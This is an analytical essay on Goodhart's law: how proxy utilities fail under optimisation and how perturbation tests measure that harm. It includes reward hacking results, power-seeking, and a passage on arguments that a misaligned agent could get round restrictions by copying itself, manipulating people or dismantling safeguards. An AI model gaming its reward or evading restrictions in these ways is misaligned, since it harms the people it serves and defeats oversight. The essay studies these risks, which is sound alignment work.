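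The first theorem assumes that V increases with the attributes V counts, but doesn't assume the same of U, so it also covers a proxy that measures something of no value in itself. If people care only about x, and the agent maximises y because the two have usually been correlated, the agent will reduce x to its minimum wherever x and y compete for resources. Neth suggests that this explains why correlations disappear under optimisation.

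### Neth's dilemma for decision theory

According to decision theory, people should maximise expected utility, and Neth asks which utility function they should use. People can write down a narrow function, such as profit, but not a broad one that might capture everything they value. Maximising the narrow function will eventually do harm if Actual Balance holds.

One reply is that decision theory requires people to have coherent preferences, not to write down a utility function. Someone who prefers a to b and b to c, for example, must also prefer a to c. Representation theorems show that a person whose preferences satisfy all the axioms acts as if maximising some utility function. Neth answers that this gives too little guidance, because an AI system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone.

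He concludes that decision procedures based on maximising some measure of outcomes are often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to effective altruism and cost-benefit analysis. Discovering and maximising U is worthwhile whenever the value given up to do so is less than the Goodhart loss. Otherwise he favours pursuing the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to build a better one. He admits that people may struggle to tell whether U is falling, or whether the optimisation is the cause.

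The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who plans to maximise a fixed, narrow function without limit. It is much less of a problem for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a government choosing between two bridge designs doesn't reduce anything to its lowest possible level. Neth accepts that proxies can improve things in the short run, and his results don't show how long that lasts.

### When the weights are wrong

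A proxy can also include everything people value but weight it incorrectly. Neth mentions using x + y when x and y don't matter equally. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that increase with the same attributes as U and differ only in how they trade one against another. An agent with such a proxy at least ends up on the Pareto frontier, where raising one attribute always means lowering another. But if the attributes are bounded, every point on the frontier is the unique best state for some proxy of this kind. So if people would hate some point on the frontier, some such proxy leads there. For example, a restaurant agent might value both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce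 them.

How wrong the weights must be to cause harm depends on how the goods trade off against each other. In the reader's example, gaining one unit of x always means giving up one unit of y. V = x + 0.9y therefore leads to the same result as ignoring y, while V = x + 1.1y leads to the true optimum. In the happiness-and-beauty world, each extra unit of one good means giving up more of the other than the last unit did, so errors in the weights do harm more gradually. Halving the weight on beauty lowers U from 6.64 to 6.47. Any weight below 1/19 is as bad as leaving beauty out, because the agent then reduces beauty to zero.

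A model with logarithmic utility gives an exact formula for the loss. Suppose an agent shops for a household and spends a share fⱼ of the budget on good j. Leaving out a constant that depends on prices and the size of the budget, the household's utility is

U = Σ cⱼ log fⱼ

where cⱼ is the true weight of good j and the shares add up to 1. Each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. U is highest when the last unit of money does equally well on every good, which means cⱼ/fⱼ is the same for all of them. The best share is therefore fⱼ = cⱼ/C, where C is the sum of the weights.

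The agent has estimates ĉⱼ with sum Ĉ, so it maximises V = Σ ĉⱼ log fⱼ and spends ĉⱼ/Ĉ on each good. The Goodhart loss L is the utility of the best budget minus the utility of the agent's budget:

L = Σ cⱼ log(cⱼ/C) − Σ cⱼ log(ĉⱼ/Ĉ)

L = Σ cⱼ log(cⱼ/ĉⱼ) + C log(Ĉ/C)

This equals C times the KL divergence between the true and estimated shares. It is zero when every estimate is wrong by the same factor, since the shares are then still correct.

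The table shows the loss for two goods that each have a true weight of 1 when the agent gets the first weight right and the second wrong. The last column compares this loss with 1.02, the loss from a default of spending 90% on the first good and 10% on the second.

| Estimated weight of second good | Share spent on it | Loss | Worse than the 90:10 default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | No |
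| 0.5 | 33% | 0.12 | No |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.11 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3.24 | Yes |
| 0 | 0% | Unbounded | Yes |

A moderate error lowers utility only a little, and even an estimate of half the true weight gives clearly higher utility than the default. Omission is the extreme case of underweighting, and here the loss is infinite because the logarithm gives a household with none of a good a utility of minus infinity. If the household already had a small stock of each good, so that U = log(f₁ + 0.1) + log(f₂ + 0.1), omitting the second good would lower utility by only about 1.19. The stock plays the same role as a floor in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

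Overweighting one good can be worse than underweighting it, because overweighting takes money from all the others. If ten goods each have a true weight of 1, estimating one weight at 0.01 lowers utility by about 3.6, whereas estimating it at 100 lowers utility by about 19.3.

### Random errors in the weights

To find the average loss, suppose the true weights and the errors are both random. Let log cⱼ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation η, so that a larger η means the goods differ more in value. Let log(ĉⱼ/cⱼ) follow an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first term of L then averages zero, leaving the average of C log(Ĉ/C). With many goods, both sums are close to their expected values, which gives

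average L ≈ k × (σ²/2) × e^(η²/2)

where k is the number of goods. Doubling σ therefore quadruples the loss. The approximation works best when k is large and η and σ are fairly small. With a single good there is nothing to misallocate and the loss is zero, but the formula still gives a positive number.

Harder optimisation can improve true utility on average even when the average loss is positive. Simulations of the model draw 1,000 random budgets, rank them by V and average their true utility U over many draws of the weights and errors. With σ = 1, a typical error multiplies or divides a weight by about 2.7. Average U then rises all the way up the ranking, from about −50 for the budget 200 places from the bottom to about −37 for the one at the top. Picking the budget with the highest V is therefore the best use of the ranking, even though it will sometimes be a bad choice.

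With σ = 3, weights are typically wrong by a factor of about 20. Average U rises until roughly the 950th place and then drops sharply over the last 50, so a budget at the 95th percentile of V has higher U on average than the one with the highest V. This happens because V often gives one good nearly all the weight, and the budgets with the highest V spend very little on the others. The drop is largest when there are few goods and their true weights are similar.

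## How does a perturbed-utility test work?

Noise, omissions and wrong weights in a proxy utility can all make optimising it harmful. In each case, people end up worse off if the loss from the proxy's error is larger than the gain on the proxy. A perturbation test compares the two using guessed errors.

### The condition for harm

Armstrong derives the condition in *All I know is Goodhart*. He starts from the definition of harmful over-optimisation:

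E(U|π0) > E(U|π*)

Since U = V + W and expectations add, this is the same as

E(V|π0) + E(W|π0) > E(V|π*) + E(W|π*)

Collecting the W terms on the left and the V terms on the right gives

E(W|π0) − E(W|π*) > C, where C = E(V|π*) − E(V|π0)

C is what optimisation gained on the proxy. It can't be negative, because no policy has a higher expected V than π*. The left-hand side is what optimisation lost through the error. A fall in W is therefore harmful only if it exceeds C.

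Rescaling U or V can change the size of W but not the verdict. Doubling U, for example, makes the error 2U − V. That error falls by C plus twice the fall in U, which is more than C exactly when U falls.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains three cases in which the inequality holds by design. The true reward is known, and each proxy adds a bonus b to three state-action pairs, so the error W is −b for every visit to one of those pairs. Harm occurs when π* collects more than C in extra bonuses compared with the default. The researchers chose the pairs and the size of the bonus to make the proxies fail. The three proxy-optimal policies were at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return, while the reference policy was at the 40th.

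### The nail factory

Armstrong's example is a factory where U is the number of true nails and V is the number of straight pieces of metal. W is then minus the number of pieces that aren't nails. He expects a powerful agent maximising V to take over more and more of the world's metal production, so that V rises while U falls sharply. He gives no figures, so those here are invented.

By default, the factory makes 100 pieces of metal, all of them nails, so V and U are both 100 and W is 0. The V-optimal policy makes 10,000 pieces and no nails, so V is 10,000, U is 0 and W is −10,000. V gains 9,900 and W loses 10,000. The inequality holds by 100, the number of nails lost.

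The margin is narrow because V rose so much. If the optimised factory had made 150 nails among its 10,000 pieces, W would have fallen by only 9,850. People would have had 50 more nails than before, even though 98.5% of the output would have been scrap.

If the error had the opposite sign, people would value V − W, which is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. This mirrored utility, U′ in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, rises from 100 to 20,000 under the same policy.

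W and −W can never both satisfy the inequality. If W falls by more than C, which is at least zero, then −W rises, so it can't also fall by more than C. The changes in V + W and V − W always average C. In the factory example, they are −100 and +19,900, which average 9,900.

W′ and −W′ both fail the inequality whenever the expected error changes by no more than C in either direction. So if a tester's candidate set contains −W′ for every W′, at most half of the set can indicate harm. Armstrong separately treats the inequality as evidence about W.

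### Two tests

The inequality, the factory and V − W are Armstrong's, but he doesn't describe a test. The two procedures below are reconstructions. One applies his inequality to guessed errors. The other comes from operations research, the mathematical study of problems such as running warehouses and transport fleets. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, Tan and Hartman (2011) say the typical approach is to solve the problem again for different values of an uncertain parameter, and warn that this can take very long when the problem is large.

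The fixed-policy test keeps the policy and changes only the scoring:

1. Find π*, choose a default π0 and calculate C.
2. Choose a candidate set of errors W′.
3. For each W′, calculate E(W′|π0) − E(W′|π*).
4. Count W′ as a warning if the result exceeds C.

This needs no further optimisation, only the expected value of each W′ under two policies.

The re-optimisation test lets the policy change too:

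1. For each W′ in the candidate set, find the policy that maximises V + W′.
2. Score all these policies, along with π* and π0, under V and under every perturbed utility.
3. Compare the policies and their scores.

Both tests assume that π* is the best policy for V, which is worth checking when π* comes from a learning algorithm. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent moves around a grid containing pits. With a reward of 20 for falling into a pit, the best policy heads straight for the nearest one, and the algorithm learned that policy in all ten runs. In another setting, the agent also headed for pits, but this was not optimal for the reward as written. The tool's developers at first mistook this for reward hacking, where an agent exploits a badly written reward. Only a comparison with the calculated optimum showed that the learning was at fault.

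Re-optimisation is only interesting if the factory has a third option. Suppose it could make 4,000 nails and no scrap, since nails take more work than plain pieces of metal. The table scores each policy under V and four perturbed utilities, two of which include only part of the error.

| Policy | V | V + 0.5W | V + 0.8W | V + W | V − W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: 100 nails | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
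| Scrap: 10,000 pieces, no nails | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Nails: 4,000 nails | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Best policy | Scrap | Scrap | Nails | Nails | Scrap |

The scrap policy is π*. The other two policies make no scrap, so their scores never change.

The fixed-policy test compares the scrap policy with the default in each column. It gives a warning only under V + W, where scrap scores 0 and the default scores 100. The re-optimisation test checks whether scrap is still the best policy in each column, and it flags V + 0.8W as well as V + W. Under V + 0.8W, scrap still scores 20 times as much as the default, but 2,000 less than making nails. If V + 0.8W were the true utility, maximising V would produce a Goodhart loss without doing harm.

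The scrap policy scores 10,000 × (1 − t) under V + tW. It scores lower than the nail policy once t exceeds 0.6, and lower than the default once t exceeds 0.99.

The table also shows why the second step of the re-optimisation test scores every policy under every utility. Under V + W, the factory that adopted π* gets 0. A tester who looked only at the best score in each column would miss this. They would see 4,000 under V + W, far above the default's 100, and might conclude that the error does little damage.

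### How the two tests are related

Write M(V) for the best achievable expected utility:

M(V) = max over π of E(V|π)

For any one policy π, expected utility is linear in the utility function. Doubling V doubles the expected utility, and adding W to V adds E(W|π). *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this to agents that act over many steps by representing a policy as its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward. The possible lists form a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise, so some corner is always optimal.

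M is therefore the highest of a collection of linear functions, and this makes it convex. Take two utility functions V₁ and V₂ and a blend that gives them weights q and 1 − q. The best policy for the blend scores at most M(V₁) on V₁ and at most M(V₂) on V₂, so

M(qV₁ + (1 − q)V₂) ≤ qM(V₁) + (1 − q)M(V₂)

An agent that can choose a separate policy for each utility function does at least as well on average as one that must use a single policy for both.

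*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis, proves that with finitely many states M is made of flat pieces that meet at creases. It also credits Jacob Stavrianos with showing that M is sublinear, which implies that M(V₁ + V₂) never exceeds M(V₁) + M(V₂). M is therefore convex, though a corollary in the thesis mistakenly concludes that it is concave.

Now suppose a tester adds the error gradually, using V + tW and raising t from 0. If the agent keeps π*, its score is

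E(V + tW|π*) = M(V) + t × E(W|π*)

This is a straight line in t. M never drops below it, because π* is always available, and the two are equal at t = 0. Suppose also that π* is the only V-optimal policy and that there are finitely many policies. Every other policy then has lower expected utility than π* by some margin at t = 0, so π* stays best while t is small, and M equals the line over that range. The slope of M at V in the direction W is therefore E(W|π*), a result economists call the envelope theorem. Tan and Hartman give the same slope for their models, as long as the original policy remains optimal.

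In the factory, E(W|π*) is −10,000. M starts at 10,000 and falls linearly to 4,000 at t = 0.6. Beyond that point, the agent would switch to nails, so M stays at 4,000 while the scrap policy's score keeps falling. At the crease, t = 0.6, the two policies tie and M's slope changes from −10,000 to 0. The pit example also has a crease, at a pit reward of 7.774, above which heading for the pit becomes optimal.

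The slope also shows that even a small error matters a lot if π* encounters it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a model with a terminal goal, which people value for itself, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward R but commits the agent to a very long wait in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of just R/20, the proxy-optimal policy stays at the instrumental goal forever, although the true reward for staying there is not positive. When R is large, the error is only about a twentieth of the largest reward, but π* encounters it at every step.

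For a small enough error, then, the two tests give π* and the re-optimised policy the same score, and re-optimising adds nothing. For larger errors, the change in the best achievable score splits into two parts:

M(V + W′) − M(V) = E(W′|π*) + [M(V + W′) − E(V + W′|π*)]

The first part is the change in π*'s own score. The fixed-policy test uses this together with the matching change for the default to measure whether people would have been better off under the default. The part in square brackets is the agent's gain from switching to the best policy for V + W′. It equals the Goodhart loss if V + W′ is the true utility. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) calls this quantity the suboptimality gap, and notes that it is zero only when the policy is optimal for the given reward. In the factory, the full error W lowers the best possible score by 6,000 and the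 scrap policy's score by 10,000, so switching to nails would recover 4,000.

Because M is convex, the re-optimised scores average at least M(V) whenever the candidate errors average zero, so a rise is not a sign of robustness. For example, suppose W and −W are equally likely. The scrap policy scores 0 or 20,000, which averages 10,000, the same as its score under V. The re-optimised policies score 4,000 or 20,000, which averages 12,000. The optimiser's curse works in the same way. The suboptimality gap is more informative, because it measures how much utility we would lose by keeping π*.

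### How much error a policy can survive

Tan and Hartman work out how much the rewards can change before the best policy does. In their example, a business sells an item for $150, can store three of them, and faces demand for zero, one or two items per period with equal probability. Its managers estimate that placing an order costs $40 and owing a customer an item costs $100, but they are unsure of both figures. Under these estimates, the best policy is to restock to three whenever one item or fewer is left. Starting with no stock, this policy earns a total discounted profit of $843.50.

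By the envelope theorem, each 1% rise in the ordering cost initially lowers this total by $1.96. The policy stays optimal if the ordering cost is between 46% below the estimate and 4% above it. Beyond 4%, a business with one item left should wait before ordering. If the penalty for owing an item may also be wrong, the policy is certain to stay optimal only while both estimates are within about 2% of their true values.

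A change of policy can matter very little, even though this result makes the policy look fragile. Tan and Hartman don't report what happens to profits beyond the 4% limit, but their model is small enough to solve again. With an ordering cost 5% above the estimate, keeping the old policy loses about 40 cents out of $834. With an ordering cost of $60 (50% above the estimate), the old policy earns $745.50 and the new best policy about $772. The old policy's profit falls by $98 at this higher cost, and re-optimising recovers only about $27 of that.

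Tan and Hartman also prove that the set of errors under which a policy stays optimal is convex, so if π* stays optimal under two errors, it stays optimal under every weighted average of them. The set of errors that pass the fixed-policy test is also convex, because the inequality is linear in W′. A tester therefore needs to check only the extreme combinations of errors.

Their method for several errors at once can be adapted from optimality to harm. Suppose the tester suspects N kinds of error, F₁ to F_N, each present with an unknown strength between −τ and τ. Let Dᵢ = E(Fᵢ|π0) − E(Fᵢ|π*), the amount that π* loses through error i at full strength. In the worst combination, every error works against π*, and the total loss is τ times the sum of the sizes of the Dᵢ. So π* can't do harm as long as

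τ ≤ C / Σ|Dᵢ|

In the factory, with W as the only suspected error, this limit is 9,900/10,000 = 0.99, while the limit for staying optimal is 0.6. A tester who checks whether the policy is still the best will therefore flag it well before one who checks whether it is still better than doing nothing.

*Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) applies a re-optimisation test to policies for when to repair a digital twin, a computer model that tracks a physical system. Its reward values were engineering choices, so the researchers perturbed them in three ways: multiplying all the rewards by 0.5 or 2, multiplying only the penalties by 0.5 or 2, and adding random noise of three sizes. Each time, they solved for the best policies again and simulated 200 runs of every policy. The optimised policies mostly still did better than simpler rules and taking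 no action. With full information about the system's state, the best policy changed only under the largest noise, and only occasionally, in states where two actions had nearly tied.

The first of these perturbations could not have changed the best policy, because it only rescaled the rewards. Stretching the penalties was a real test, since it changed the size of the penalty for a mismatch relative to the benefit of a repair.

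### Expected and attainable utility

Neither test directly detects one kind of damage. A V-maximiser might leave W where it was but take away people's means of changing it.

This distinction came up in a discussion of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post arguing that agents with many different goals do best by gaining power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of ends. Its author says that Goodhart's law alone doesn't explain why optimising a proxy would be catastrophic rather than just less than ideal, and suspects that power-seeking explains it. The post states that its theorems don't prove that power-seeking is bad for other agents.

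A commenter asked whether the argument shows that optimising some quantity X makes another quantity Y fall, or that it makes Y harder for anyone else to optimise. The commenter thought the first claim could not be true in general. Suppose X is the number of paperclips and Y is something nobody is trying to change, such as the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses. If maximising X could be expected to lower every such Y, it would also have to lower 1 − Y, and the two can't both fall. The author agreed that Y need not fall, but still expected it to become harder for people to optimise.

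The commenter's symmetry argument rules out harm from both W and −W because the expected value of a single policy is linear in the utility function. Attainable utility is the maximum that people could still achieve, so it isn't linear, and the attainable values of Y and 1 − Y can both fall.

Suppose Y is the position of a dial, currently at 0.5, which people can turn anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. An agent then takes the power supply to make paperclips, and the dial sticks at 0.5. If nobody was going to touch the dial, the expected values of Y and 1 − Y are both still 0.5. But the highest attainable value of each has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5. These two maximums always add up to at least 1, because Y and 1 − Y add up to 1 at every position of the dial. The excess over 1 is the range through which people can still move the dial, which has fallen from 0.8 to 0.

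Losing control often lowers expected value too. The commenter thought that the number of happy people, unlike the bicycle ratio, would probably fall, because the world is already set up to keep it high and a misaligned agent could disturb that. The fixed-policy test can detect the damage to anything that needs upkeep, if its model includes the upkeep and runs long enough to show the decline.

To measure attainable utility directly, the tester must also run π0 and π* up to some date, then work out the most W′ that people could still achieve from each resulting situation. Re-optimising V + W′ doesn't measure this, because it gives the agent a different goal from the start. In the factory example, re-optimising shows that 4,000 nails were possible, but if the V-maximiser has already turned all the metal into scrap that nobody can rework, people who take over the factory afterwards can't make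 any.

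## What do a passed test and a failed test establish?

The result of either test depends on which errors the tester tries. Two short proofs show that π* must pass if all the candidate errors are small enough, and must fail if the tester admits every possible error.

### Candidate sets that settle the result in advance

Suppose the expected values of U and V never differ by more than ε, whatever the policy. Let π_U be the best policy for U. Then

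E(U|π*) ≥ E(V|π*) − ε ≥ E(V|π_U) − ε ≥ E(U|π_U) − 2ε

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher expected V than π*. The Goodhart loss is therefore at most 2ε. It reaches 2ε if V scores the two policies equally while overrating π* by ε and underrating π_U by ε. The blog post *Bounding Goodhart's Law* gives this result for agents that act over many steps.

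The same limit means that no candidate can reduce π*'s gain over the default by more than 2ε. So π* passes the fixed-policy test whenever C, its gain on the proxy, is at least 2ε. In the nail factory, C is 9,900, so no candidate that changes every policy's score by less than 4,950 can produce a warning. Any other policy with the same gain would also have passed, regardless of its effect on the nails.

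Now suppose the tester admits every possible error. Take any feature f of outcomes whose expected amount differs between the two policies, and let d = E(f|π0) − E(f|π*). Set W′ = kf, where k has the same sign as d and is larger in size than C/|d|. Then

E(W′|π0) − E(W′|π*) = kd > C

and π* fails. If the optimised factory keeps its lights on for 300 more nights a year than the default one, a utility function that deducts 34 nails per night condemns it. The policy that makes 4,000 good nails fails in the same way, since its gain is only 3,900. A policy can pass an unrestricted test only if it produces the same expected amount of everything as the default.

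Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a related result by fixing the two reward functions and varying the policies. They call U and V hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. If the agent can randomise its actions in any way, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for V doesn't avoid the problem.

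This standard is much stricter than the fixed-policy test. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot used to clean those two rooms and switches to the attic, U falls from 2 to 1. But if it used to clean nothing, every policy that maximises this proxy improves on the default.

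### Approximation and generalisation

A reader of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* objected that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation, not approximation. The reader accepted the 2ε bound but pointed out that in the standard examples, such as the cobra bounty, V isn't even approximately right once conditions change.

The work assumes a limit on the angle between the true and proxy rewards. One of the researchers replied that this measure weights every state and action equally, however rarely they occur. Two rewards can therefore look close on familiar behaviour and still be far apart by that measure. This reply defends the theorem, but it doesn't help a tester who has only seen familiar behaviour. The researcher conceded that many of the quantities involved are hard to estimate.

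Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also reject uniform limits on the difference between the proxy and the true reward. They find that in many realistic cases the two differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. In a comment on *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, Abram Demski similarly thought it more realistic to assume a low average error over some distribution, such as the plans that people might think up. Even then, a maximiser can seek out the few cases with enormous errors.

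*Bounding Goodhart's Law* distinguishes between giving the right things the wrong value and giving high value to the wrong things. Suppose an agent can move along a line, and U gives 1 per step on one short stretch and 0 elsewhere. A proxy that gives 0.8 on that stretch differs from U by at most 0.2 and still sends the agent to the right place. A proxy that instead gives 1 on a neighbouring stretch sends the agent there, where U is 0.

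The post also shows that the limit doesn't have to hold everywhere. The fixed-policy test depends only on how far V underrates the default, E(W|π0), and how far it overrates the optimised policy, −E(W|π*). V can be far too low for outcomes that neither policy reaches, so the post recommends setting V too low rather than too high when information is scarce.

People can usually observe the default, so they have some hope of measuring the first amount. The second is harder to measure because π* leads to whatever V scores highly. The post gives an illustration, which it calls very flawed, in which the designer first fits V to human behaviour that people have already scored. The designer then repeatedly finds the best policy for V and lowers V on what that policy does, without letting V underrate the human behaviour. If this succeeds completely, the final policy is at least as good as the human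 one.

### What a pass guarantees

Suppose π* does at least as well as π0 under V + W′ for every W′ in the candidate set, and the true error W is in that set. Then U = V + W is one of the utilities tested, so π* does at least as well as π0 under U, and there is no harmful over-optimisation.

The set can contain infinitely many candidates, but if it is a polytope (a solid with flat faces, in any number of dimensions), the tester can establish that π* passes everywhere in it by checking only the corners, because the comparison is linear in W′. If π* instead fails at every corner, it fails everywhere in the polytope, and a tester who is sure that W lies inside can be sure of harm.

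The same shortcut finds the worst possible Goodhart loss as well as the worst possible harm. This loss is the suboptimality gap, the amount that re-optimising would recover. The gap is the convex function M minus a linear one, so it is also convex, and its largest value over a polytope occurs at a corner.

Laidlaw and colleagues use another infinite set, which contains every true utility that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the default policy. Designers choose proxies that seem to track the goal in ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as vehicles behave like typical human drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues use a positive correlation to derive a lower bound on how much a policy improves U.

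The core of such a bound takes a few lines. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages under π0. Then V can be split as

V = rU + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is uncorrelated with U under π0 and has average 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy π can change the average of Z by at most √χ², where

χ² = Σ P(x|π)² / P(x|π0) − 1

and x runs over pairs of states and actions. This is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far π has moved from the default. So if V has risen by more than √((1 − r²)χ²) standard deviations, U must have risen too.

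This protection is soon lost as optimisation gets stronger. In a one-step choice where V follows a bell curve and r = 0.9, a policy that picks at random from the default's top 10% by V has χ² = 9. It needs a gain in V of about 1.3 standard deviations and achieves about 1.75, so U is certain to rise. For the top 1%, χ² is 99, and the policy needs a gain of about 4.3 but achieves only 2.7. U may still rise, but some utility with the same correlation would fall. If a policy does anything that the default never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

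### What a pass can miss

The guarantee requires W to be in the candidate set, but sometimes no candidate set can include it, because each candidate error is a function of outcomes as the model describes them. If the factory model records only pieces of metal and nails, no W′ can penalise the factory for poisoning a river, because the model doesn't distinguish a clean river from a poisoned one.

Even with the right W, the test can fail to detect harm if the model mispredicts what π* will do. In another comment on *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, David Manheim pointed out that its results assume a correct model and no adversary, and so cover only regressional failures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies what can happen when the model is wrong. It calls two models of the environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Across all policies that depend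 only on the current state, any two models are exploitable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them ranks all policies equal.

Choosing from a finite list of policies helps less with models of the environment than with rewards. For almost any such list, there is an informative proxy reward that never reverses the true ranking of the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* fixes a small gap in Skalse and colleagues' proof of this, then shows that the corresponding conditions don't guarantee the same for models of the environment.

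It also calculates how far a model's results can differ from reality. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most 0.001. If the agent effectively looks 10 steps ahead, one policy can score up to about 0.09 higher in the model while the other scores up to about 0.09 higher in reality, out of a possible total of 10. At 100 steps, both gaps can reach about 9 out of 100. Even with this small error per step, if π* passes a 100-step test by a margin of 5, it could still be worse than the default in reality.

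Candidates can also repeat the proxy's mistake. Managers who wrote V by thinking about what leaves the factory gate will probably do the same when they write alternatives to V. If every candidate overrates π* by the same amount, every margin is too favourable to π* by that amount, and averaging the results doesn't remove the error. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons can share errors in this way.

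Comparing V with W′ also requires a common scale. Suppose the model does include the river, rated from 0 to 10, and the optimised factory lowers the rating from 8 to 3. The test gives a warning if a point is worth more than 1,980 nails and a pass if it is worth less. The model doesn't determine the exchange rate, so the tester would do better to report the threshold of 1,980 nails per point than just a pass or a warning. Losses under different candidates have no common scale either.

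### False alarms

A failure shows that π* would be harmful if a particular W′ were the true error. The failure caused by the deduction for factory lights is a false alarm, because nobody cares that much about dark factories. Laidlaw and colleagues give a more extreme example where the supposed proxy is the true reward with its sign reversed. Maximising it would lower U, but they don't count this as reward hacking because it was never a reasonable proxy. For the same reason, a tester shouldn't learn anything from a failure under W′ = −2V, which turns the utility function into −V.

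A tester could keep only the candidates that agree with past experience. This removes −V, but policies still fail the test too easily. Let p be the probability that π* leads to an outcome that never happens under the default. If W′ subtracts more than C/p from the utility of every such outcome and is zero elsewhere, then V + W′ agrees with V on everything the default produces, and π* fails. A tester who admits all such candidates will reject any policy that might do something new, such as find a cure for cancer.

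To exclude candidate utility functions, as well as to include them, a tester therefore needs evidence about what people value. If the tester assigns each candidate a probability, the total probability of those that fail is the probability of harm, given the tester's beliefs. This total is more useful than a count of failures, because anyone can raise the count by adding candidates that nobody believes.

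### When passing the test becomes the goal

A developer whose policy fails might search for the policy with the highest V that passes. This search turns the test into part of the proxy in a precise sense. If the agent can randomise between policies, the result also maximises

E(V + Σ λᵢ(V + W′ᵢ)|π)

for some weights λᵢ, none of them negative. This is a standard result about maximising a linear function under linear constraints. A candidate has zero weight if the chosen policy passes it with room to spare. The developer is now maximising a new proxy, V with some of the candidates mixed in, and this proxy has an error of its own.

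Suppose the factory's managers suspect that some of its output isn't nails, so they test its scrap policy under a W′ that subtracts 1 for every piece without a point, and the policy fails. The factory then makes 9,000 pointed pieces of soft metal that bend when hit. This new policy passes the test, but U is still 0.

If W is in the candidate set, the conditional guarantee holds however the developer found the policy. But if the developer searched for a policy that would pass, a pass is much weaker evidence about errors outside the set. Without such a search, success on a varied set of candidates gives some reason to expect success on similar, untried errors. With one, the policy may have passed only because the developer looked for one that would. Holding back some candidates for a single final check would help, as an independent second set of estimates does against the optimiser's curse,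 but only until someone uses those candidates to choose between policies.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) make a similar point about repeatedly updating an AI's goal with human feedback. If the process never ends, the AI can treat it as one long task of maximising human approval. They consider such methods promising, but not a complete solution.

### What a model must contain

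Kovarik and colleagues ask what a formal model would need to be at all informative about the most extreme version of Goodhart's law, the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They compare the problem to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle that dispute, however accurate it is otherwise.

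The argument they examine begins with the difficulty of specifying values in full, since concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define formally. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Enough disruption would kill people, who depend on that environment. Restrictions would fail against a powerful enough agent, which could work through other people, build copies or tools, dismantle the restrictions, or do something its designers hadn't foreseen.

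A model that could help to evaluate this argument must meet several conditions:

- Things people care about, such as humans and harm, are not basic building blocks of the model. An environment with one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" is no use.
- The agent can alter or dismantle almost any part of the environment.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has at least one of the four ways round restrictions. For example, the environment might contain other agents who react flexibly, or let the agent copy itself.
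- Its designers tried to make it a reasonably accurate model of the problem.

To prove anything, experts must also be able to find near-optimal strategies and show that they are near-optimal. The real world meets every condition except this one. Each condition makes a model more complex, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting them all may be too complex to analyse. Experiments might require building the dangerous system itself. The researchers conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if it is real.

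The nail factory doesn't meet most of these conditions. "Nail" is a basic category in the model, the metal can only become nails or scrap, and nobody can die. Passing a perturbation test there wouldn't be evidence that extreme optimisation is safe, nor would failing one be evidence that it ends in extinction. Simple models can still help with simpler questions, such as how much stock a shop should order. Kovarik and colleagues also accept that researchers could divide the extinction argument into parts and study each in a manageable model.

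### Are human values fragile?

Whether tests with small perturbations are informative depends partly on a long-running dispute about human values. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, so the future may lose almost all its worth if even one component is removed. For example, a civilisation without boredom might replay its single best experience forever, and one without consciousness might flourish with nobody there to enjoy it.

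In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument for this claim, and the closest he finds is extremal Goodhart. If the correlation between U and V breaks down outside familiar options, a maximal V is no evidence of a high U. The expected U is then that of a random possible outcome, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to anyone.

Carlsmith says this isn't conclusive without a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks. In the benign case described earlier, U keeps rising even as the correlation disappears, which supports that reservation.

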